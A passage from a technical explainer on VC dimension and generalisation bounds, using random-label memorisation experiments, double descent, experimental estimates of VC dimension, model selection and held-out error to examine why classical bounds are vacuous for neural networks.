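√( (ln(2n/h) + 1) / (n/h) ).

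| Examples per unit of h (n/h) | Bound on the gap |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.30 |
| 2.7 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 840 | 0.10 |

The number of training examples n must exceed about 2.7 times the VC dimension h before the bound on the gap between training and test error falls below 1. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes about 840h examples. Burges reports that with 10,000 examples, the bound exceeds 1 when h/n exceeds 0.37. A bound above 0.5 is already useless, even for a classifier with no training error, because a coin flip gets half of all yes/no questions right.

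The linear email classifier with 10 features has h = 11, so about 9,300 emails are enough for a gap of 0.1. Neural networks are usually trained on far fewer examples per unit of h.

### Small networks on handwritten digits

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, calculated upper limits on h for some small ReLU networks. They trained the networks on 55,000 images from MNIST, a set of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and tested them on another 10,000. The fourth column below applies the 2.7h rule to their figures.

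| Hidden layers | Parameters | Upper limit on h | Images needed for a bound below 1 | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 26 million | 70 million | 1.8% |
| One of 1,200 | 943,000 | 56 million | 150 million | 1.8% |
| Two of 300 | 326,000 | 26 million | 70 million | 1.5% |
| Two of 600 | 832,000 | 66 million | 177 million | 1.6% |
| Two of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 187 million | 501 million | 1.5% |
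| Three of 600 | 1,193,000 | 121 million | 324 million | 1.3% |

Every network had a training error of 0.2% or less, so the actual gap between training and test error was below two percentage points. Vapnik's bound would fall below 1 only with more than a thousand times as many images.

These are upper limits, and the true values of h may be much smaller. The layer-by-layer count from the last section cuts the limit for the first network from 26 million to about 11.5 million. But for the bound to be useful with 55,000 images, h would have to be below about 20,500, and the first network's h is at least 313,600. This lower limit comes from a ReLU version of a method Eric Baum described in 1988 for shattering points with a single hidden layer of threshold units.

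The network can produce every labelling of 313,600 points in the 784-dimensional space of images, provided no hyperplane contains more than 784 of them. For any labelling, the rarer label covers at most 156,800 points, which we can split into 200 groups of 784. Just as three points in ordinary space lie on a plane, the 784 points of a group lie on a hyperplane, and it misses all the other points. Three ReLU units with parallel boundaries can produce a narrow ridge along this hyperplane, positive on it and exactly zero a short distance away. The 600 units therefore make 200 ridges, one for each group. The output unit adds up the ridges and subtracts a small constant, so its total is positive only at the points with the rarer label. If the rarer label is the negative one, reversing the signs of the output unit's weights and constant gives the right labelling.

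The exact h of this network is therefore between 313,600 and 11.5 million, and every value in that range makes the bound vacuous for 55,000 images, so finding the exact value would not help. By the same construction, 42 hidden units are enough for h to exceed 20,500. Dziugaite and Roy reach a similar figure, 72 units, from the rule of thumb that a network's h is at least its number of parameters.

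### A vision transformer

ViT-B/32 is a transformer with about 88 million parameters that cuts an image into squares of 32 × 32 pixels and treats each square as a token. Its usual training set, ImageNet, has 1,281,167 images. If the network answers a yes/no question, such as whether a picture shows an animal, and uses 32 bits per parameter, its VC dimension h is at most about 2.8 billion. At that value, Vapnik's bound would fall below 1 only after 7.5 billion images, nearly 6,000 times as many as ImageNet has. Yang and colleagues' formula for hard attention gives an even larger upper limit on h, about 34 billion before any constant factor.

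The proven lower limit on h is much weaker for this architecture than for the digit network. The last layer is a linear classifier on 768 numbers, so h is at least 769 if the earlier layers can produce suitable inputs for it. If h were 769, Vapnik's bound would be 0.07. The proofs therefore don't rule out a useful bound, and the evidence against one comes from experiments.

### Networks that fit random labels

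In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much a network can memorise. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats and ships. They trained each network once on the true labels and once on labels drawn at random, keeping the architecture, the optimiser and its settings the same. The results below are for training without regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting).

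| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

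The networks fitted the random labels in the training set almost perfectly but learned nothing general from them, since their test accuracy was about the 10% that guessing gives. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. The networks also fitted the training set when the experimenters scrambled the pixels of each image or replaced the images with random noise. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger network called Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of the random labels and got 0.11% right on the test images.

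A bound that depends only on h, n and δ has the same value for the true labels as for the random ones, because all three are the same in both runs. With random labels the actual gap is about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound of this kind must be at least that large in both runs. With the true labels, small Inception's actual gap was about 14 points. This argument doesn't depend on the size of h or the constants in the formula, so a sharper proof can't bring such a bound below about 90 points.

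### From ten labels to two

Vapnik's bound and the VC dimension apply to yes/no labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 10 or 1,000 classes. They write that the same observations hold for related binary problems, and a short argument supports this for a network with ten outputs. The argument counts classes 0–4 as yes and classes 5–9 as no. Replacing each yes with a random class from 0–4 and each no with a random class from 5–9 turns a random yes/no labelling into an ordinary random labelling with ten classes. The network can fit that labelling, and grouping its answers recovers the original yes/no labels.

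Dziugaite and Roy also trained their network with one layer of 600 units on the 55,000 digit images with random binary labels. After 120 passes through the data, its training error was 0.7% and its test error was 50.8%. Any valid bound that ignores the distribution must therefore be at least 0.5 for this network and this number of images. With the true labels, the network had a test error of 1.8% after 20 passes.

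The Sauer–Shelah lemma turns such results into lower limits on h. It implies that a class able to produce more than half of the 2ⁿ labellings of n points has an h of at least n/2. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, n/2 is 25,000, and at that h Vapnik's bound is already 1.09.

Fitting one random labelling out of the 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible ones does not prove that the class can produce more than half of them, but it is strong evidence that h is above 24,000. If h were 24,000, the class could produce fewer than one in 10¹⁷ of the labellings, so it would almost certainly fail to fit the first one drawn at random. With h = 24,000 the bound is 1.08.

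The count also works when the fit is imperfect, as long as we allow for the mistakes. The digit network got about 385 of its 55,000 random labels wrong, which still implies an h of at least about 19,600 and a bound of 0.99. For Inception V3, whose grouped answers would be wrong on at most 4.8% of the images, h is at least about 257,000 and the bound at least 0.81. These two bounds are technically not vacuous because they are below 1, but both are above the 0.5 expected error of a coin flip.

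### Recent versions of the test

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ViT-B/32 in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained the network on ImageNet's true labels and attached an extra linear layer to its last set of features to predict random labels. Only this layer learned from the random labels, so they had no influence on the features. By the end of training, the layer correctly predicted about 70% of the random labels on the training images. The network had therefore kept enough detail about individual images to tell most of them apart.

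With a single yes/no output, the extra layer would be a linear classifier on 768 features, with h = 769, and could fit at most about 55% of 1.28 million random yes/no labels. The layer does better with many classes because each class has its own weights. If we group the classes into yes and no, the network gets at least 70% of the training images right, while on new images with random labels it would get 50%. A bound for the network with this grouping must therefore allow a gap of at least 20 percentage points, so the value of 0.07 that h = 769 would give is too small.

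Language models memorise random data as well. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers in the style of OpenAI's GPT, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, on uniformly random data. The amount a model stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that the amount stored also grew roughly linearly with parameter count in much smaller transformers, trained on random datasets of 1,000 to 9,300 examples. It treats its figures as the amounts achieved in training, not as upper limits on capacity.

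At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would store about 25 billion bits. If it could store that many random yes/no labels, its h would be at least about 12.6 billion, by the n/2 argument. The last section gave an upper limit of 112 billion for 16-bit weights, so we would know h to within a factor of nine, a much narrower range than the proofs give.

Language models, unlike image classifiers, have far more data than parameters. Suppose this model trains on 10 trillion tokens, and each one counts as a yes/no example, such as whether the next token is a comma. Even with h = 112 billion, that gives 89 examples per unit of h, and Vapnik's bound is 0.26. But the theorem requires independent examples, and tokens in the same document are far from independent. If documents average 1,000 tokens and each document counts as one independent example, there are only 10 billion examples.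 That is fewer than the lower estimate of h, so the bound is vacuous again.

### What the learner can reach

The construction with 200 ridges uses finely tuned weights that an optimiser might never find. The standard optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from small random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error on a few examples. It may reach only a small part of the class. Zhang and colleagues call the richness of this reachable part its effective capacity. If the effective capacity were small, a VC bound with a smaller h could apply to the reachable part, and good performance would have a classical explanation.

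Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the random labels count against this explanation. A network trained on random labels has a true error of 90%, and a small class keeps the training error close to the true error. If the reachable part were small, the network would make many mistakes on the training set. Zhang and colleagues ran the ordinary optimiser and found almost none. The lower limit of about 25,000 on h therefore holds for what the optimiser reaches on these images as well as for the whole class.

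AlexNet was an exception. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, it failed to fit random labels, although it still reached 77.36% accuracy on the test set when trained on the true labels. The experiment therefore gives no lower limit on the effective capacity of AlexNet trained this way. Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

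A guarantee that covers every distribution cannot narrow the reachable part further, to the classifiers that SGD finds when it trains on real photographs with true labels. That set may well be small, but its members depend on the distribution of the data.

### Learners with infinite VC dimension

Some learners succeed even though their class has infinite h. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. It can store any number of points with any labels, so h is infinite and training error is zero. Burges notes that the bound is then invalid, yet the classifier can perform well. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, as examples accumulate, its true error approaches a limit of at most twice the lowest error any classifier could achieve. This does not conflict with the proof that classes with infinite h are not learnable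 in Valiant's sense, because they did not give a number of examples that is enough for every distribution.

A Gaussian-kernel machine scores a new input by adding up contributions from the training examples. Each contribution has an adjustable weight and fades with distance along a bell curve. Some choice of weights will produce any given labelling of any set of distinct points, so h is infinite here too. Zhang and colleagues fitted such machines exactly to the training labels, with no regularisation. On CIFAR-10 the test error was 46%, against 90% for guessing, and it fell to 17% when they first passed the images through a network with random filters.

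Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses examples like these to argue that many kinds of model can both fit noise and generalise well. One is a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. It can pass through pure noise, but if the data lie near a simple curve, the penalty keeps the fit close to that curve. As a yes/no classifier of a single number, a polynomial of degree 150 has an h of 151 with or without the penalty. This is because the penalty changes which member of the class the learner prefers, while the VC dimension depends only on which members the class contains. Wilson argues that some older bounds do account for such preferences, and a later section covers these.

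Ensembles, which combine many classifiers, are another case in which the VC bound and the true error behave differently, because the class grows with every member added. The forest of 501 trees in an earlier section had an h of at most about 17.7 million, and this limit roughly doubles if the number of trees doubles. Yet Leo Breiman proved in 2001 that the true error of a random forest settles at a fixed value as the number of trees increases, so the bound keeps getting worse while the error levels off. In boosting, which adds rules one after another, the number of rules is often chosen from the data. The class is then not fixed in advance, and the analyst has to cover every possible number of rules, as in structural risk minimisation.

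### The worst distribution

None of these cases contradicts the VC theorem, because a learner without a guarantee for every distribution may still do well on the distributions it is used on, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress. The guarantee must also cover a distribution with random labels, on which the networks have a huge gap between training and test error. Photographs with true labels follow a different distribution, but a bound that holds for every distribution has to allow for the larger gap.

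Noise creates a similar problem even on realistic data. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong at random, so the best possible classifier has a true error of 10%. A learner that always fits its training set perfectly has zero training error, so its gap is at least 10 points however much data it has, and no valid bound on that gap can shrink towards zero. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, their networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of noise, and test error rose steadily with the noise.

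Reducing a network's ability to fit random labels does not reliably reduce its true error. Becker and colleagues added a penalty that discouraged the features from carrying information about the random labels. For ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy.

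### Double descent

In the classical picture, test error forms a U as the class grows, because a class that is too small misses real patterns and one that is too large fits noise. Structural risk minimisation is a method for choosing the class at the bottom of the U. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, 2018) described a longer curve. Test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit the training set perfectly, and then falls again as the model grows. The paper named this double descent and reported it for neural networks, decision trees and ensembles.

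The peak is easiest to understand in a linear model fitted by least squares. With 800 examples and 800 features, usually only one set of weights matches every label, and those weights may be so large that predictions on other inputs are erratic. With 2,000 features, infinitely many sets of weights match the labels, and the standard method picks the smallest, which tends to give a smoother fit. Adding more features allows still smaller weights.

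Double descent is a problem for anyone who uses the VC bound to choose a model's size. The class of linear classifiers on N features has VC dimension h = N + 1, so with 800 examples the bound becomes vacuous at about N = 300 and gives no reason to add more features. Double descent need not contradict the bound, though, because an upper limit on the error can rise while the error itself falls.

It is also unclear how often the second descent matters in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, possibly because early stopping and similar techniques remove the peak. The paper adds that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Alicia Curth and colleagues, who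 found that the curve for several learners became U-shaped again when they replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. That study did not cover deep networks.

### The reply from VC theory

Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, argue that critics have used the wrong h and the wrong bound. In their view, the h that matters belongs to the set of solutions that the learner actually selects. For linear classifiers whose weight vector w is short, they use a limit from Vapnik's work on support vector machines,

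h ≤ min(‖w‖², N) + 1,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This holds if all the examples lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. When N is small, N sets the limit, and h grows with the model. Past the interpolation threshold the sum of squares takes over and shrinks as N grows, so h falls and the bound falls with it.

They also replace Vapnik's square-root bound with another of Vapnik's bounds, which is much smaller when training error is near zero. For a training error of exactly zero, and apart from a small confidence term, it limits the true error to

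(a₁h/n) · (ln(a₂n/h) + 1).

The theory gives worst-case constants of a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 2. Lee and Cherkassky use 3 and 1 because these values matched the test errors on several datasets.

The main experiment used 800 images of the digits 5 and 8 for training and 2,000 for testing. With 2,000 random features and a least-squares fit, ‖w‖² was 3.3 and the test error was 3.7%. Using 3.3 as h in the formula gives a bound of 8.0%. With the worst-case constants the bound is 11.9%, and even Vapnik's square-root bound gives 17%. These bounds are low mainly because h is small, and the choice of constants matters less. As N changed, the curves of the bound and the test error also had the same shape.

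The approach has an advantage over counting parameters. When the experimenters corrupted some labels, the weights grew, and the bound rose along with the test error. A measure that depends on the selected solution can thus differ between clean and noisy labels, while the h of the whole class stays the same.

However, the calculation does not give a guarantee, partly because it requires the examples to lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Lee and Cherkassky only rescale each feature to between −1 and 1, so a point with 2,000 features can lie about 45 from the origin. ‖w‖² must then be multiplied by the square of that distance. In the worst case, the limit on h goes back up to 2,001, and the bound is vacuous with 800 examples.

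The constants are another weakness. For clean data the paper also tries a₁ = 1, which follows the test error more closely. But with 5% of the labels corrupted, the calculated value falls below the actual test error, so the formula with a₁ = 1 is an estimate rather than a bound. With a₁ = 3 it stayed above the test error in the cases tried, but there is no proof that it always will.

The two sides also use the term VC dimension differently. Lee and Cherkassky write that it depends on the training algorithm, whereas by the standard definition it belongs to a class. The difference is partly one of wording, since one can define a class of classifiers with small weights and apply the theory to that. Even then, ‖w‖² limits a relative of the VC dimension, which counts a point as correctly labelled only if it lies clear of the boundary by some margin. Lee and Cherkassky acknowledge that others call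 this the fat-shattering dimension. An analyst must also fix the list of allowed weight sizes before seeing the data, which structural risk minimisation can handle while only slightly loosening the bound.

Small weights do not reliably indicate a small true error. Zhang and colleagues fitted kernel machines to the MNIST digits with and without a preprocessing step. Preprocessing increased the length of the solution's weight vector from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%. The two machines use different features, so their weights are not on the same scale, but choosing the machine with the shorter weight vector would have given the worse classifier.

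For deep networks, the reply is mostly a hypothesis. Lee and Cherkassky write that the effect of SGD on h is difficult or impossible to work out analytically, so they restrict their main neural network test to wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with well-separated classes. They estimate h as ‖w‖² for the output layer alone. With 2,000 hidden units, this estimate was 2.3, the test error was 3.1%, and the calculated bound on the error was 5.9%. However, the bound for linear classifiers assumes features fixed in advance, so it does not cover the learning in the hidden layer.

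## Can the VC dimension be estimated by experiment?

A class with a large VC dimension can fit almost any labels on a small set of points, so the errors a learner makes on arbitrary labels give information about the VC dimension, h. *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine* (Vapnik, Levin and LeCun, 1994) uses these errors to estimate h. The procedure requires no proof about the class, only a learner that can be trained many times on artificial data.

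### Flipping half of the labels

1. Draw 2n examples and split them into two halves.
2. Reverse every label in the second half.
3. Train the learner on all 2n examples together.
4. Restore the original labels and record the difference between the classifier's error rates on the two halves.
5. Repeat with fresh examples, average the differences, and do the same for several values of n.
6. Find the h whose theoretical curve passes closest to the averages.

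Reversing the labels on the second half makes the learner look for the classifier whose error rates on the two halves differ most. Suppose a classifier's error rates, by the original labels, are e₁ on the first half and e₂ on the second. By the reversed labels its error rate on the second half is 1 − e₂, so its training error on the merged set is (1 − (e₂ − e₁))/2, which is lowest when e₂ − e₁ is largest. This difference is 1 if the classifier fits the merged set perfectly and 0 if it gets half the labels wrong.

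The 1971 proof behind the VC bound also compares error rates on two samples of n examples, and the same kind of argument limits the average largest difference. The limit is 1 if n is at most h/2. Above that, it is proportional to (ln(2n/h) + 1)/(n/h) when n/h is small, and to the square root of that expression when n/h is large. Vapnik and colleagues joined these cases into one curve. With t = n/h and s = (ln(2t) + 1)/(t − 0.14927), the curve is

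Φ(t) = 0.16 · s · (1 + √(1 + 1.2/s)) for t of at least 0.5, and 1 below that.

They found the constants 0.16 and 1.2 numerically and treated them as the same for every class. The constant 0.14927 makes the two parts of the curve meet at t = 0.5.

| n/h | Height of the curve | Matching training error on the merged set | Vapnik's bound on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.41 |
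| 1 | 0.72 | 14% | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 25% | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 36% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 40% | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 47% | 0.25 |

For example, if the average difference at n = 110 is 0.19, then n/h is about 10 and h is about 11. The average difference is 1 whenever n is below h/2, so a measurement of 1 shows only that h is at least 2n.

### How well it recovers known values

Linear classifiers on d features have VC dimension h = d + 1, which makes them a natural test of the procedure. According to McDonald and colleagues, the procedure recovered this value, and the way the artificial data were drawn did not affect the result. They also say it can fail when the examples are too regular or depend on one another.

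The estimates vary because each measurement comes from a random sample. Shao, Cherkassky and Li (2000), in *Measuring the VC-Dimension Using Optimized Experimental Design*, reduced the error by choosing the sample sizes unevenly and repeating the training more often at some sizes than at others.

The success on linear classifiers is weaker evidence because the curve does not seem to describe the best classifier in the class. Take 10 features, so that h = 11, and n = 11, where the curve's height is 0.72. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that linear classifiers can produce exactly half of all labellings of 22 points in general position in 10 dimensions. A learner that always found the best linear classifier would reach a difference of 1 about half the time. In most other cases it would get only one or two points wrong, so its average difference would be above 0.9. On the curve, 0.9 corresponds to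 an h of about 17.

A linear classifier fitted by least squares gets about 84% of 22 random labels right, which gives a difference of 0.68. The curve gives 0.72, and the two values stay close at larger n. The published constants therefore suit learners like this one, which don't achieve the fewest possible mistakes. Most practical learners don't either, because finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in general.

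Vapnik, one of the method's inventors, soon questioned its basis with Bottou and Cortes. Their paper *On the Effective VC Dimension* (1994) points out that the method assumes the real relation between error and sample size has the same algebraic form as the VC bound. They argue that this assumption needs justifying because the bound greatly overestimates the error. They proposed a measure of capacity that depends on the training algorithm and the data, so it is a property of the learner instead of the model class.

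Mpoudeu (2017), in *Use Of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension in Model Selection*, found the procedure unstable in practice. Mpoudeu also doubts the derivation of the curve, because it conditions on an event whose probability shrinks to zero as n grows.

### From an estimate to a guarantee

Even a good estimate cannot simply replace h in Vapnik's bound. The estimate varies from one set of simulations to the next, and if it falls below h, the bound may allow for fewer labellings than the class can produce. The stated confidence of 1 − δ then no longer holds.

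McDonald and colleagues repair this by adding a safety margin r to the estimate. They prove that the estimate misses the true h by more than r with probability at most

13 · exp(−R · c₂ · r² / 36,864),

where R is the total number of training runs over all sample sizes, and c₂ measures how strongly the curve responds to a change in h. One can then use the estimate plus r in the bound, provided one adds the chance of a miss to the chance that the bound fails. For the linear email classifier, suppose the estimate is 11 and r is 1. With 10,000 emails, the bound on the gap rises from 0.099 to 0.103. If the simulations also have a 5% chance of missing, the total chance of failure rises from 5% to just under 10%.

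The loss in the bound is therefore small, but the theorem requires a very large number of runs. Setting the probability to 0.05 and r to 1 gives R = 36,864 × ln(260)/c₂, or about 205,000/c₂. The constant c₂ is the average, over the sample sizes, of the square of the curve's smallest change per unit of h. The curve depends only on n/h, so adding one unit to a large h barely changes it. With the published constants, the change is at most about 0.41/h, so c₂ is at most 0.17/h², where h is the largest value the analyst considers possible. The theorem then requires at least 1.2 million × h² runs, which is about 146 million for h = 11.

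A margin proportional to h requires fewer runs for large classes. With a margin of 10% of h, the minimum is about 120 million runs for any h, though each run needs a number of examples comparable to h.

Far fewer runs may be enough in practice, because the proof uses little more than the fact that each measurement lies between 0 and 1. Changing one of the 2n examples can change the largest difference by at most 1/n, so its standard deviation is at most 0.25 at n = 8. Averaging 200 runs reduces this limit to 0.018. At n = 8, the curve's value changes by about 0.037 per unit of h near h = 11, so 200 runs would usually put the estimate within one unit of 11.

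Both calculations assume, as the theorem does, that the average difference lies exactly on the curve. If the curve is wrong, more runs will not correct the estimate. With a learner that always found the best linear classifier, the estimate would settle well above 11, and the theorem's error probability would not apply.

The proof is also disputed. Mpoudeu writes that the theorem "as stated is not true", because one inequality does not follow from the argument given for it, but expects some version of the theorem to hold. Two years later, in *Model Selection via the VC Dimension*, Mpoudeu and Clarke (2019) credited McDonald and colleagues with showing that the estimate converges to the true value, and did not mention the gap.

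### Neural networks

Stochastic gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the neural network classifier with the lowest training error. A low estimate may therefore mean that the class has a low VC dimension, or that the optimiser missed classifiers in the class.

For the digit network with one layer of 600 units, the experimental estimate is far below the true VC dimension. Reversing half of a set of random labels gives another set of random labels, so fitting random labels to 55,000 images amounts to one run of the procedure at n = 27,500. In the last section, this network had a training error of 0.7% on such labels, which means a difference of 0.986. On the curve, that difference corresponds to an h of about 53,000. The construction with 200 ridges proves that h is at least 313,600.

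A perfect fit would have shown only that h is probably at least 55,000, because the procedure cannot measure an h larger than the number of examples in each run. Measuring this network's h would take more than 313,600 images per run. Artificial images could provide that many, but the network would have to be retrained on them hundreds of times. The 7-billion-parameter language model, whose h is perhaps 12.6 billion, would need more than 12.6 billion independent examples per run.

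*Computing the Vapnik Chervonenkis Dimension for Non-Discrete Settings* (Mouhajir and Nechba, 2023) proposes testing for shattering by training, instead of using the curve. If a learner that minimises training error reaches zero on every labelling of a set, the class shatters the set. Testing a single set of 20 points this way takes up to 1,048,576 training runs. For networks, the test can prove that the class shatters a set but not that it doesn't, because the optimiser may miss a solution that exists. Even failure on every set tried would not rule out that the class shatters another set of the same size.

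There seem to be no published measurements of h for large modern networks by either method.

### Choosing a class by the bound

The main practical reason to estimate h was structural risk minimisation, which chooses among nested classes by minimising the sum of the training error and the bound on the gap between training and test error. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues call this sum the guaranteed risk. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik contrasts structural risk minimisation with minimising training error alone and reports systematic improvements in recognising zip codes.

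Suppose 10,000 emails with 10 features are to be classified by polynomials of degree 1, 2 or 3, with the training errors below.

| Degree | h | Training error | Bound on the gap | Sum | Sum if h is overestimated fourfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 66 | 6% | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 286 | 3% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

With the correct h, the method picks degree 2. With upper limits on h that are four times too large, it picks degree 1, which makes more than three times as many mistakes on the training set. Overestimating h pushes the choice towards small classes, even if every class is overestimated by the same factor. For neural networks, the proven upper limits may be dozens of times too large, which would strongly favour the smallest network on the list.

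The bound can be misleading even when h is known exactly. *Model Selection and Error Estimation* notes that a penalty valid for every distribution may be too conservative for the actual distribution, and that this criticism led to penalties computed from the data, which a later section covers.

### Does it choose better than other methods?

The usual alternatives are simpler. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) penalises a model in proportion to its number of parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does too, but its penalty per parameter grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, n. Cross-validation measures error on examples kept out of the fit. Researchers have mostly compared the methods on regression, where the model predicts a number. For linear regression, the VC dimension h is the number of parameters, so nobody has to estimate it.

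VC theory gives a harsh penalty for regression. *On the Selection of the Order of a Polynomial Model* lists it beside the classical ones, each as a factor by which to multiply the average squared error on the training set. If p is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples N, the VC factor is

1 / (1 − √(p − p ln p + ln N/(2N))).

With 100 examples and 10 parameters, the VC factor is 2.47, while one of Akaike's formulas gives 1.22 and the formula behind BIC gives 1.26. With 100 examples and 80 or more parameters, the VC factor is infinite, so the method excludes these models however well they fit.

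Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman compared structural risk minimisation with AIC and BIC in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2001) and concluded that it "performs poorly overall". Cherkassky and Ma, in *Comparison of Model Selection for Regression* (2003), attributed this result to a loose interpretation of the method. In their tests on linear models, subsets of features and nearest-neighbour regression, structural risk minimisation predicted better than AIC on every dataset and about as well as BIC.

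In their reply, *Note on "Comparison of Model Selection for Regression"*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2003) admitted careless errors in their simulation. Cherkassky and Ma had found some of these in the source code that Hastie and his colleagues supplied. Hastie and his colleagues changed their verdict to "the performance of SRM is mixed", and complained that the criticism made too much of a two-page section of the book.

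Neither side's results show that the VC method has an advantage over BIC, which needs only a count of parameters. The one-nearest-neighbour classifier has infinite h, so the bound needs a substitute for h in the nearest-neighbour tests. The theory does not settle which substitute to use, and Cherkassky and Ma proposed a practical estimate of nearest-neighbour complexity. The VC method's performance on such models depends as much on the quality of that estimate as on the bound.

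### A newer estimator for regression

Mpoudeu and Clarke tried to make estimation reliable enough for model selection. They suggest that the 1994 method never became widely used because its curve did not follow the measured differences closely enough. In their version, the analyst splits a resampled dataset in two, fits one model to each half, and measures each model's error on the other half. The theoretical curve has a simpler form, c·√((h/n)·ln(2en/h)), and they fit both c and h to the data. To choose a model, the analyst estimates h for each candidate and picks the one whose number of variables is closest to its estimate.

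In a simulation with 70 relevant variables and 700 examples, the estimated VC dimension of the correct model was about 61. With 2,000 examples and better-chosen sample sizes, it was about 70. For models with too few variables, the estimate was just the smallest sample size in the experiment. As a rule of thumb, the method needs about 15 examples per variable. With less data, small changes in the chosen sample sizes can change the estimate a lot.

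They also predicted the winner's average speed in 103 editions of the Tour de France from the year and the distance, using candidate models with one to five terms built from these two variables. The 1994 method estimated the VC dimension as 20 for every candidate, again the smallest sample size used. The new method estimated it as 4 each time and so selected the four-term model, as AIC and cross-validation did. BIC selected three terms.

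On 2,912 measurements of wheat yield, the new method selected 14 terms, while all seven methods it was compared with, including AIC, BIC and cross-validation, selected one, the weight of a kernel times the number of kernels per square metre. Mpoudeu and Clarke consider the 14-term model the only reasonable choice, since a plot of the data shows that the single term is only an approximation. But the 14-term model's cross-validation error was 0.6% higher than the one-term model's, so the extra terms did not improve prediction.

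The wheat estimates also show that the new method no longer measures the richness of a class. The fifteen smallest of the 27 candidate models all had estimates of 13 or 14, including the one-term model, whose VC dimension is 1 or 2 depending on whether one counts the intercept. Mpoudeu's thesis describes the target as the complexity of the process that generated the data. That may help in choosing how many terms a model should have, but Vapnik's bound requires the VC dimension of the class the learner picks from.

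## What does error on held-out data give instead?

Most people who build classifiers don't use h. They keep some examples out of fitting and measure the share that the finished classifier gets wrong. This share is the held-out error, and the guarantee it gives doesn't depend on how rich the class is.

### Mistakes as coin flips

Vapnik's bound has to cover every classifier in the class because the learner picks one after seeing the training examples. Held-out examples play no part in that choice, so the classifier gets each one wrong independently with probability p, its true error. As Hsu (2023) notes in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*, the number of mistakes on n held-out examples follows a binomial distribution. The held-out error has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.2 percentage points for a true error of 5% and 10,000 examples.

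Since p is unknown, a guarantee needs a limit that holds for every p. Hoeffding's inequality provides one. The held-out error differs from the true error by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the margin ε is 0.014. The formula does not include h, W or L, so ε is the same for a linear classifier with 11 parameters and a transformer with 7 billion.

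For linear classifiers on 10 features, Vapnik's bound gave a gap of at most 0.099 with 10,000 training examples, and it would need about 790,000 to reach 0.014. About 150 held-out emails limit the true error as tightly as the 0.099 bound does. This comparison slightly favours the held-out set, because its emails are additional to the training data, whereas Vapnik's bound uses the same data to train the classifier and to bound its error. But splitting the original 10,000 emails into 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing still gives a margin of only ±0.030.

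The exact binomial distribution gives a narrower interval than Hoeffding's inequality. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) sets the upper limit at the largest true error that would have a reasonable chance of producing so few mistakes, and finds the lower limit in the same way. For 38 mistakes on 100 examples and 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error between 0.26 and 0.50, and the exact calculation puts it between 0.30 and 0.47. The relative difference is larger when mistakes are rare, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the variability of a fair coin whatever the error rate. For 100 mistakes on 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, it gives 0 to 2.4%, and the exact calculation gives 0.8% to 1.2%.

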